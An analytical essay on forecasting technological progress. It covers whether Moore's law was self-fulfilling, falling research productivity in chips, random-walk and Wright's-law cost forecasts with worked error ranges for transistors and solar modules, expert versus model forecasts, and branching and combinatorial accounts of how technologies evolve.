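Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* and the author of *The Technium*, argues that exponential improvement in chips was largely inevitable. His best evidence is that similar trends began before anyone had noticed them. The density of magnetic disks began to grow exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article and about half a century before the trend was named Kryder's law. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of reading DNA, reviewers objected that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. Kelly also cites Ray Kurzweil's estimates of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, which rise exponentially from about 1900, through mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and transistors.

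Carlson and Kryder both told Kelly that better chips were not the main cause of the other trends. Carlson attributed most of the fall in DNA costs to new methods, cheaper chemicals and running many reactions in parallel. Kryder said that disks and chips depended on different physics and manufacturing.

These cases show that steady exponential improvement does not require a roadmap or a famous prediction. Targets may still affect its speed, and Kelly doesn't deny this. He thinks the direction of the curve is inevitable but that economic conditions set its slope. One of his examples supports the view that targets matter. For about 35 years IBM raised the density of its disks by about 25% a year, which let it keep comfortable profit margins. In 1990 it ordered an increase of 60% a year and spent more on research. By the late 1990s density across the industry was growing by over 100% a year,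 and the doubling time had fallen from 37 months to less than 12.

The new target appears to have accelerated improvement by changing investment, but smaller competitors were already improving faster than IBM, so competition could have produced both the target and the acceleration.

Kelly's sample is also biased, because he looked for technologies that improve exponentially, and he says himself that most do not. He argues that if belief were enough, solar panels and batteries would have improved like chips, since investors would have been glad to believe in them too. That argument no longer holds up well, because Bits&Chips lists both among the technologies with steadily falling costs.

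Bits&Chips also reports a more specific alternative explanation from Wally Rhines, the former head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics. He found that the cost of an electronic switch, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubled. This pattern is Wright's law, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing in a schedule. If the total number of transistors ever made grows exponentially, their cost falls exponentially. But companies have to build factories before they can sell the chips, so expectations still affect how quickly production grows.

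Tuomi thinks unusual economic conditions drove the industry, not Moore's law. In his account, chip makers repeatedly made more than their existing customers wanted, and each time a new use appeared in time to absorb the excess. Calculators and digital clocks came first, followed by minicomputers and mainframes, the personal computer in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Most of these innovations came from outside the chip industry. By 2002 a new factory cost $2 billion, and companies would probably not have paid for many of those without new markets, even to keep up with the roadmap.

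Tuomi argues convincingly that the industry needed new customers, but he is less convincing about the role of belief. He also writes that the industry kept investing in the hope that Moore's law would hold and "justify the belief in technical progress". Investing ahead of demand in this way is how a prophecy can become self-fulfilling. His evidence fits better with the view that belief helped only as long as outside markets kept making the investment profitable.

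### Eighteen times as many researchers

If the target did affect investment, research spending should have risen as chips became harder to improve. It did rise, very steeply. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They use a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

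Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) measure progress as proportional growth, so every doubling counts equally. For chips, they use a doubling every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity must fall to an eighteenth of its old level. They estimate that it falls by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

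Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "researchers" by dividing the total research and development spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired, not the number actually employed, so spending on laboratory machines also increases it.

Nintil, a blog about science and technology, objects that Intel dominates the total and that some of the other companies, such as Broadcom, never made the chips plotted on Moore's law charts. Much of the money also went into designing processors, which is different work from fitting more transistors into a given area. Nintil therefore repeated the calculation with only TSMC, which designs no chips of its own, and the equipment suppliers. Their spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or about eightfold after dividing by wages.

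An eightfold rise in 20 years is faster per year than an 18-fold rise in more than 40, so research productivity still falls under the narrower choice. That choice may exaggerate the rise, however, because TSMC took over manufacturing that companies such as AMD had once done themselves, and some of the research presumably moved with it.

The choice of wages matters less than one might expect. Nintil notes that Bloom and colleagues apply American wages to companies in Taiwan and Europe, and adjusts spending for consumer prices instead. Prices rose 55.5% over the 20 years, so adjusted spending rose roughly tenfold. (Nintil gives 8.3 because it mistakenly divides by 1.8 instead of about 1.56.) Another objection is that companies duplicate each other's research, so twice as many researchers need not produce twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues allowed for this, and according to Nintil the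 decline in research productivity became smaller but did not disappear.

The more serious disagreement is about what the decline means. Bloom and colleagues concede in the working paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A constant number of researchers could still add the same number of transistors each year, even as the percentage growth fell. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, argues that we should have expected constant progress from exponentially growing effort. On that view, nothing has gone wrong with research, and the surprising assumption was that a fixed number of people could keep doubling anything. This is a fair criticism of the economic models that Bloom and colleagues were testing, but each doubling still required more research effort than the last.

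The figures do not settle the question of prophecy either. Companies that were determined to meet a target would spend more as it became harder. But companies in a fast-growing market would also spend more, simply because they had more revenue, and no target is necessary for that. It might seem that without one it would be a strange coincidence for spending to rise at just the rate that kept chips on a straight line. A slightly richer model, which Nintil also discusses, shows that it need not be. Let A be the density of chips and S the number of researchers, and suppose that

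growth rate of A = α × S / A^β,

where α is a constant and β measures how much harder progress becomes as density rises. If S grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at that rate divided by β. Spending that rises exponentially for any reason therefore produces a straight line on Moore's chart, though its slope depends on how fast spending grows.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that β is about 0.068 / 0.35, or roughly 0.2, so each doubling of density needs about 15% more researchers than the one before. That increase is small enough to overlook from one generation to the next, but over 21 doublings it multiplies the number of researchers by about 18.

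The same model gives a rough idea of what happens if companies stop hiring. With S constant, the doubling time lengthens by about 1.6 months every year, so a doubling time of 24 months grows to about 40 months after a decade. The chart of component counts would have been a straight line until the hiring stopped, so a forecaster who did not also look at research spending would have had no sign of the coming slowdown.

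## How far ahead can technology trends be extrapolated?

Hindcasts on several dozen technologies suggest that, where costs have been falling, extending the past rate gives a reasonable forecast for about ten years. The margin of error is wide, but can be estimated with a fairly simple formula. For transistors, the median forecast is a 148-fold fall in cost over ten years, with a 95% range of about 15-fold to 1,480-fold. Evidence on longer forecasts is much sparser, but suggests that costs fall somewhat more slowly than the trend implies.

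### Temporary and lasting errors

The usual way to extrapolate a cost trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost. If y_t is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, the fitted line assumes that

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t.

Here μ is the average change per year, which is negative when costs fall, and e_t is how far the cost in year t is from the line. A departure in one year has no effect on the next, so costs go straight back to the line.

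A random walk with drift has the same average change, now called the drift, but each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Written out from the beginning, this becomes

y_t = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t),

so every past shock n remains in the cost for good.

A trend line and a random walk can fit the same history about equally well and still give different forecasts for next year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted a line to the cost of electricity from home solar panels between 1977 and 2009. The cost had risen in the last few years of that period, partly because materials had become more expensive, so their forecast begins with a sharp drop back to the line. A random walk forecast would have started from the higher cost. They mention that industry experts expected the rise to be brief,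 but a forecaster without such advice cannot tell a temporary rise from a lasting one.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) reformulated Moore's law as a random walk and found that this version forecast more accurately on average than the fitted line, especially over short periods. They use "Moore's law" for any exponential fall in cost over time, which is much broader than Moore's claim about components. Below, "time trend" refers to this broader version.

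Their forecast for τ years ahead is today's cost plus τ times the estimated drift. They estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes:

estimated μ = (y_t − y_{t−m}) / m.

This formula uses only the first and last costs, so Kurzweil's method of counting the doublings between two chips is a sensible way to estimate the rate of progress if progress is a random walk with independent shocks. The costs in between are still needed to estimate the volatility K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Without K, we can't tell how reliable the estimated rate is.

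### Why the error grows faster than the square root of time

The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will occur, and the estimated drift is slightly wrong to begin with:

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + (sum of the next τ shocks).

Each new shock has variance K², so τ independent shocks contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes and has variance K²/m. A forecaster repeats the same mistake about the drift every year, so after τ years it has multiplied by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

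expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For short forecasts, the first term dominates and the typical error grows with the square root of time. The two terms are equal when τ = m, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. With ten years of data, the squared error of a ten-year forecast is twice what future shocks alone would cause over that period, and that of a 30-year forecast is four times what they would cause over 30 years. The accuracy of forecasts that extend much further than their data depends mostly on how well the forecaster has measured the past rate, though no particular year marks the limit of extrapolation.

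Because K is also an estimate, the expected squared error relative to the estimated K² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5 but only 1.06 when m is 37.

One more correction turned out to matter. Cost changes tend to come in runs, so that an unusually good year is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this autocorrelation by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

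y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}.

If θ is 0.63, a shock of 10% in one year brings another 6.3% the year after. Good and bad years then cancel out less often, and the variance of the forecast error becomes

K² × A* / (1 + θ²), where A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m).

For long forecasts based on many years of data, this is close to the simpler formula multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. Some of the autocorrelation may arise because many of the recorded costs are annual averages, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes correlated.

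### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy, household goods and food, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each, they took six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward by one year and repeated this, producing 6,391 hindcasts in all.

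The 6,391 hindcasts are far from independent, because neighbouring ones share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated many artificial datasets of the same size and shape, made the same forecasts on them, and compared the simulated errors with the real ones. The real errors grew with the forecast horizon τ roughly as the formula predicts. Without autocorrelation, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones, but setting the autocorrelation parameter θ to 0.63 gave a good match at nearly all horizons.

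Longer histories also improved the forecasts about as much as we would expect if each technology improves at a fairly stable rate. Errors fell as the window m grew from 4 to 16, the longest in the main comparison. If rates of improvement had changed often, longer windows would have made the forecasts worse by including outdated data.

The case for long forecasts is weaker for two reasons. Beyond about 11 years, there was evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast. The test also relies on very few technologies at long horizons. Only nine of the 53 have the 26 years of data that a 20-year hindcast requires. The longest history, 79 years of data on American milk, supplies 54 of the 121 hindcasts at exactly 20 years and about a fifth of all 6,391 hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference to the overall results, but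 equal weighting cannot make up for the small number of technologies with long histories.

The value of θ is uncertain too. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the real ones. When they estimated θ from the individual histories, the average was only about 0.25. The higher figure may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as gradual changes in the drift. They concede that they cannot establish whether the model is correctly specified. For a forecaster who mainly wants realistic error bars, the higher figure is still the safer choice, because it fits the errors people would have made.

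### A ten-year forecast for transistors

The price of a transistor has one of the longest and steadiest records in the dataset. Its drift is −0.50 a year, equivalent to a fall of 39% a year or a halving every 17 months, and its volatility is 0.24. There are 38 years of data, so m = 37. For ten years ahead, the median forecast is

e^(−0.50 × 10) = e^(−5) ≈ 1/148.

For the uncertainty, τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/37 ≈ 12.7. Putting this and θ = 0.63 into the formula gives A* ≈ 32.1, and the variance is

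0.24² × 32.1 / 1.397 ≈ 1.32.

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.15. A 95% range extends roughly two standard deviations either way, or 2.30 on the logarithmic scale. Since e^2.30 is about 10, the cost could be as low as a tenth of the median forecast or as high as ten times the median. Leaving out autocorrelation shrinks the standard deviation to 0.86 and the factor to about 5.5, making the forecast look almost twice as precise as the hindcasts justify.

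The table repeats the calculation for other horizons to show how the uncertainty grows. The last column gives the margin in either direction, in years of average progress. This is half the width of the band on the logarithmic scale, divided by the drift.

| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | 95% range | Years ahead of or behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.01-fold to 2.7-fold | 1.0 |
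| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7-fold to 55-fold | 3.0 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 15-fold to 1,480-fold | 4.6 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590-fold to 820,000-fold | 7.2 |

A range of cost reductions from 15-fold to 1,480-fold means that the cost expected after ten years could arrive about four and a half years early or late. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. Someone planning a product that needs transistors to be ten times cheaper can be fairly confident of having them within ten years, but the forecast is little help to an investor whose profits depend on the exact price in a given year.

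Most technologies are less predictable than transistors for their rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility across their dataset rises with the rate of improvement, and is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. By this rule, a technology whose cost falls by about 7% a year has a volatility of 0.073. Even with 37 years of past changes, the median ten-year forecast is that its cost halves, with a 95% range from no fall to a fall of three-quarters. The transistor's volatility is only about half its drift, which is one reason Moore's law has made technology look easier to forecast than it usually is.

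Processor prices are a poor test of the transistor forecast, because they are a different measure from the price of a transistor and estimates of how fast they fell disagree. The smallest fall in the model's 95% range for four years is a halving, so the forecast would have failed by Flamm's index for 2010–2014. But Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found a rate almost exactly equal to the transistor's long-run drift. The two estimates differ by more than the forecasting error they would be used to detect.

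*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and used it to predict transistor counts from 2014 to 2018. All the actual counts fell inside the prediction intervals. This is consistent with the trend having held up better for component counts than for density or price, but four years is only two doublings.

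### The technologies whose costs did not fall

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they excluded 13 whose histories did not show improvement at the 10% significance level. These include crude oil, motor gasoline, maize, cane sugar, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity. Studying only improving technologies is legitimate, but a forecaster in 1965 could not have known which technologies would still pass that test at the end of the century.

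Nuclear power shows the difficulty. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells found their first practical use on the satellite Vanguard I. Since then the cost of a watt of solar capacity has fallen about 2,330-fold, from $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled. (The estimated drift for nuclear, +0.13 a year over 20 years of data, implies something closer to a twelvefold rise. Costs varied widely between plants, and a drift estimated from the first and last figures is easily distorted by either one.)

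Because nuclear power was excluded, the published error rates apply to technologies already known to have improved, and a forecaster who has just picked a young technology should expect larger errors. The exclusion does not mean that the formula fails for nuclear power. A random walk can have a rising trend, so someone who applied the method after a decade of rising nuclear costs would have forecast further increases.

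The data were also selected in other ways. Much of the collection comes from published studies of falling costs, which seldom cover products that stay expensive. Of the 53 technologies, 39 belong to the chemical group, and much of the data on them comes from a 1972 book. Those histories stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of raw materials for many of the same products. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with random halves of the dataset and got similar results, but each half would share any bias towards smooth progress in the whole collection.

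### Wright's law

A time trend treats progress as if it came with the calendar. Wright's law, which Wally Rhines found to hold for electronic switches, ties it to production instead. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 after studying the cost of making aeroplanes. If Z is the total number of units ever made, then

cost = constant × Z^(−b),

and each doubling of Z lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). For solar modules b is about 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production goes with a 23% fall in price. One interpretation is that companies learn by making things, and so progress should speed up when they make more.

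The two laws are very hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at a continuous rate r and cost falls at a rate c. Then

Z = Z₀e^(rt) and cost = cost₀ × e^(−ct).

Solving the first equation for t and putting the result into the second gives

cost = cost₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−c/r),

which is Wright's law with b = c/r. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For transistors, c is 0.498 and r is 0.582, so b should be 0.856, and the value estimated directly from cost and production is 0.849.

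Annual production does not grow smoothly, but adding up the years evens out the fluctuations. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) calculated that if production grows at an average rate g, the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance of growth in annual production times tanh(g/2). For a product growing by 10% a year, the standard deviation of growth is therefore less than a quarter as large for cumulative production as for annual production. Over a few decades, cumulative production looks much like another straight line on a logarithmic chart.

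Nagy and colleagues compared how well six proposed laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend close behind. A law based only on annual production, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale, did worse over short periods but not dramatically worse overall. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

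Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined Wright's law with a time trend. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had such large, erratic errors that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Ten to 39 years of data per technology was too little to separate the effect of production from the effect of time. Farmer and Lafond expect that adding research spending or patents will eventually improve trend forecasts, but each addition means estimating another number from the same short history.

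Lafond and colleagues then put Wright's law in random-walk form and tested it on 51 technologies. They supplied it with the production figures that actually followed, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, it performed only slightly better than the time trend, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction. For solar modules the two forecasts were nearly identical, with average yearly changes of −0.1209 and −0.1213. An earlier test by Alberth (2008) had found Wright's law far superior, so the result may depend on the technologies and the method.

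The two laws would give very different forecasts if the growth rate of production changed. Cumulative production of solar modules had been growing at a continuous rate of about 32% a year. If that rate halved for ten years, Wright's law would forecast a price fall of about 45%, while the time trend would still forecast 70%. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which law is right. Past data can hardly show this because, as Nagy and colleagues acknowledge, their database has too few examples in which production did not grow exponentially.

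The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, since falling costs can lower prices, attract more buyers and so increase production. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence that some technologies improved rapidly before anyone had produced them in quantity, which suggests that learning through production is not the only cause. They treat the link between cost and cumulative production as well established, but not as proven to be causal. Until there is better evidence, the time trend is the simpler choice for forecasting business as usual, and Wright's law is useful mainly for asking what would happen if production changed.

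Forecasts from Wright's law can also depend heavily on a recent change in the trend. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit, found that each doubling of payload has reduced the cost by more since about 2010 than it did before. If payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year, as it has since then, the study projects that the cost will drop from about $3,800 today to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. These figures imply a fall of about 60% for each doubling. If the cost instead fell by 23% for each doubling, as it has for solar, the same growth in payload would leave it at roughly $1,900 in 2040.

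### Trend forecasts against experts

Formulas that use only past costs have generally forecast the costs of energy technologies better than experts have, even though experts also know about factories under construction and results still in the laboratory. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts made in various earlier years for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. The median forecasts from Wright's law and from time trends were closer to the actual costs than the experts' medians were, and the actual costs fell inside the models' ranges much more often than inside the experts' ranges.

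The experts' ranges were often too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same overconfidence in expert technology forecasts more widely. Experts can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They suggest herding and vested interests as possible reasons for bias in expert opinion, among others.

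However, all the methods that Meng and colleagues tested underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. In the long hindcasts, by contrast, progress was slower than forecast. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason for the underestimates is a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces. Such a change affects many technologies at once, so these misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than independent misses would be. CMCC's press release about the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, also cautions that the results cover one period and related technologies.

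Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's design rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex each component's design is and how much it must be customised for each site. They then matched the answers to the learning rates of similar technologies. When they checked the method against past costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The test covers only three technologies, all of which were built in quantity, but it suggests that it is sensible to ask engineers about the design and take the learning rate from historical data.

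### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for solar modules that can be checked against later prices. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and they used the same θ of 0.63. Their median forecast for 2030 is $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars. The standard deviation is 1.03 on the logarithmic scale, so an unchanged price lies 1.65 standard deviations above the median. They therefore put the chance of no improvement by 2030 at 5%.

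For 2025 the same formula gives

median = $0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12) ≈ $0.25,

with a 95% range from about $0.05 to $1.25. The price could have risen by half or fallen to a sixteenth of its 2013 level without contradicting the forecast. A range that wide is honest about a volatile technology, but it makes success easy to claim.

The median is a stricter test than the range. A 2025 price of $0.10 in 2013 dollars would be well inside the range, but the median does not reach that level until 2034, so the forecast would have been about nine years too slow. The published evidence suggests that the median was too high. For almost all the technologies that Meng and colleagues examined, costs in 2019 were lower than the trend models had forecast. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections remained too pessimistic, particularly about solar panels and batteries. Neither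 work compares this forecast with module prices in 2025, so they provide little evidence of how large the error was.

Farmer and Lafond were less confident about extrapolating production than cost. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and they calculated that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error range for that figure and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. This matters for Wright's law, because using it to forecast the cost in a particular year requires a forecast of production.

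### Whose production counts?

Applying Wright's law also requires deciding which products belong to the same technology. *The structure of technological learning* examines this problem for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. They come in several designs, and a company that builds one design may or may not learn from the others. The study found that different reasonable assumptions about this learning lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

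The difference can be large. Suppose manufacturers have built one gigawatt of a new design and 32 gigawatts of all designs together, and that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. They then build one more gigawatt of the new design. If only experience with that design counts, cumulative production has doubled and the cost falls by 20%. If experience with every design counts equally, cumulative production has risen by about 3% and the cost falls by 1%. The forecaster has to choose a figure in this range by judging how much the designs have in common.

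## What does it mean to say that technology branches?

The cost of electrolysers is hard to forecast partly because the technology has branched into alternative designs, some of which will end while others lead to further designs. People who compare technology to a branching tree often mean more than this, however. They tend to run together four claims, which have different consequences for a forecaster:

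- Designs split into separate lines of descent. If so, a forecaster has to know which line a trend belongs to, because the record of one design may be a poor guide to the next.
- Lines recombine. A forecaster who watches only one line will then miss improvements that come from others.
- The set of possible next inventions depends on what already exists. This would let a forecaster list some of the inventions that are one step away, but very few of those that are five steps away.
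- Early accidents decide which line wins. In that case even perfect knowledge of the competing designs would not identify the winner in advance.

There is good evidence that designs split and recombine, and that existing technology limits what people can invent next. The role of accidents is harder to establish, and economists still dispute the two best-known cases, the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor.

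### Paradigms and trajectories

The economist Giovanni Dosi gave an influential account of how designs split. In philosophy of science, a paradigm is a set of shared assumptions and model solutions that guides researchers towards certain problems. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) argued that engineers have paradigms too. A technological paradigm is a shared approach to a chosen set of problems, using particular scientific principles and materials. A trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm.

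Once engineers had settled on building transistors in flat layers on silicon, for example, they largely agreed on what to improve, and Moore's law records progress along that trajectory. Because it counts components per chip, it can't be extended back to vacuum tubes, which weren't built on chips. Kurzweil's figures for calculations per second per $1,000 can be, because every calculating machine has a speed and a price. Whether a trend can continue through a change of paradigm therefore depends partly on what the forecaster chose to measure.

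According to the STEPS Centre's summary of his paper, Dosi argued that technical and economic factors interact in selecting a paradigm. He therefore thought two simpler theories were incomplete: that customers' demands pull new technology into existence, and that scientific advances push it. This interaction makes the choice of paradigm hard to forecast, since neither market research nor scientific knowledge would be enough alone.

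A new paradigm also has a short history. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a ten-year cost forecast based on five yearly changes has more than twice the expected squared error of one based on 37, even if the old and new technologies are equally volatile.

Dosi's theory is less helpful for recognising a new paradigm when it arrives. The fin-shaped transistor of 2012 was a new design, but engineers went on improving the same qualities. One could call it a new paradigm or another step along the same trajectory, and the theory has no clear test to decide which.

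### Variation and combination

In *The Evolution of Technology*, the historian George Basalla (1988) argued that every new artefact grows out of earlier ones, even those that seem entirely new. The first transistor, for instance, had fine metal contacts pressed against a piece of germanium, much like the crystal detectors in early radios. In his account, inventors produce far more variants than society can use, and society selects among them for economic, military and cultural reasons.

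Basalla also pointed out that the branches of technology often merge, unlike those of a family tree of animals. The car combined the internal combustion engine with parts of the bicycle and the horse-drawn carriage.

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist and engineer W. Brian Arthur described combination as the main mechanism of technological change. He argued that small modifications alone could not turn a piston engine into a jet engine. Inventors had to combine different components, such as compressors and turbines, which others had developed for other purposes. Each new technology can then become a component in later ones.

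Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak had tested this idea in 2006 with a simulation. They started from one simple electronic logic gate and let a program join components at random, keeping any circuit that came closer to a function on a list of useful ones. The program eventually built a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so the number of functions it could conceivably compute is

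(2^9)^(2^16) = 2^589,824 ≈ 10^177,554.

Blind search would have had no realistic chance of finding the right one. The program succeeded because simpler circuits were useful on their own and then served as parts. Complicated circuits appeared only when the list included these intermediate circuits. But the researchers wrote the list themselves, so the simulation can't explain where real demand for intermediate technologies comes from.

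Branching gives forecasters a reason to watch components as well as products. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the aeroplane, which combined gliders with internal combustion engines. Someone in the 1890s who extrapolated only the performance of gliders would have had no reason to expect powered flight.

### Why the record is a network

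Some researchers have used biologists' methods for reconstructing family trees to trace the history of manufactured objects. Niles Eldredge, a palaeontologist who collects cornets (brass instruments similar to trumpets), first drew the history of 36 of them as a tree, based on 17 features of their construction. The tree fitted badly because the same innovations appeared in many lines. In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets, in which separate lines can rejoin. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, describes the change from tree to network.

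Instrument makers copied from one another. In one well-documented case, the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the instrument, from the right of the valves to the left around 1855. The change caught on quickly in Britain, and by the 1860s makers were also applying it to the cheaper cornets they still sold with an older type of valve. A strict tree cannot represent this, because features in a tree pass only from ancestors to descendants, and this one passed from a newer line into an older one.

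Designs can also come back after they have died out. The style of cornet that dominated the late nineteenth century nearly disappeared around 1900, but makers have since revived it. Unlike an extinct animal species, an abandoned design can be revived from drawings and old instruments, so a forecaster should be careful about assuming it won't return.

The exact links in the cornet network are uncertain. Tëmkin and Eldredge computed two trees and a network from the same data, drew the network's cross-links onto one of the trees, then removed the links that had no support in the other tree. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anybody else could repeat the procedure, but the history of Courtois's bell doesn't depend on it.

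Research on another instrument shows that a reconstruction can depend heavily on which features researchers count. The Baltic psaltery is a plucked string instrument played by Baltic, Finnic and Slavic peoples. *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History* (Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora, 2012) compared 15 of them using 80 physical and 20 symbolic features. The instruments mostly grouped by their makers' language when compared on physical features, but more by geography when compared on symbolic ones, perhaps because decorations spread between neighbours who kept their own methods of construction. Giving the symbolic features three-quarters of the weight changed the closest relatives of two medieval Novgorod instruments from Baltic to Finnic ones. The sample is small and the researchers chose the weights, so the study is a stronger reason to distrust confident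 family trees than to accept a particular history.

Programming languages are a larger and more modern case. Valverde and Solé (2015), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages*, found that new languages combine improved parts of several earlier ones, and that designs pass widely between lines. New languages also appear in bursts, when a technical or social change opens up new uses. Valverde and Solé took the record of which languages influenced which from Wikipedia, as they explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*. Editors probably record the influences of famous languages more fully than those of obscure ones, which would exaggerate the importance of the famous ones but is less likely to have created the whole pattern of borrowing.

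*Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a study of looms and languages among Kra-Dai-speaking peoples in Asia, found that looms changed in bursts while basic vocabulary changed gradually. Technology is less tree-like than biology, but the difference is one of degree. Gray, Greenhill and Ross note that biological evolution is also often far from tree-like.

If lines merge, there may be no single right answer to which line a product belongs to. An electrolyser, for example, can inherit its electrodes from one line and its casing from another. This makes Wright's law difficult to apply to electrolysers, and a better family tree would not solve the problem.

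### One step away from what exists

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, coined the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things that do not exist yet but are one step away from things that do. He first had chemistry in mind, where the set consists of new molecules that existing ones can form in a single reaction. In technology, the step might be a modification of an existing product or a new combination of several. Each step changes the set, because a new invention makes others possible.

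Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, studied a simple mathematical version. Let M be the number of different things that exist at time t. Then

M at time t + 1 = (1 − μ) × M + the sum of α_i × C(M, i) for i from 2 to M.

Here μ is the fraction of things that disappear in each period, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and α_i is the fraction of those combinations that produce something new. If nothing disappears and every combination works, the sum is 2^M − M − 1, and the equation reduces to

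M at time t + 1 = 2^M − 1.

Starting from two things, the number grows to 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10^38. Nobody thinks technology grows like that, but if few combinations work, the growth is similar, only delayed. With two things and a success rate of one in 10,000, the explosion takes about 7,800 periods to arrive, and the number barely grows for most of that time. Growth speeds up because each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations.

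In one variant, Cortês and colleagues let each thing produce modified versions of itself at a rate of 1% per period, while combinations succeed only one time in a million. At first M grows exponentially at 1% per period. At around period 210, when M is about 17, combinations take over and growth explodes. Roughly 50 periods earlier, when M is 10, combinations add only about 1% as much as modifications do, so a forecaster looking at the curve would see a nearly perfect exponential and have essentially no warning of the change.

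The warning applies only if the model is roughly right, and there is little evidence that it is. Koppl and colleagues used a version of the equation to explain why world output per person stayed low for thousands of years and then rose steeply after about 1800. They allowed combinations of up to four goods and fitted the model to world output from AD 1 to 2015. In their model, such a rise is certain to happen eventually, but when and where it happens is largely accidental, so they don't think England needed any special culture or institutions to industrialise first.

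The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model has nine parameters and Koppl and colleagues took the world's population from historical estimates instead of having the model generate it. Population was nearly flat for most of history and then rose steeply, so the researchers put part of the shape they wanted to explain into the model. They also had no count of the different goods in the world to compare with M. The model shows that combination could produce a long period of slow growth and then a sudden take-off, but many other mechanisms could too.

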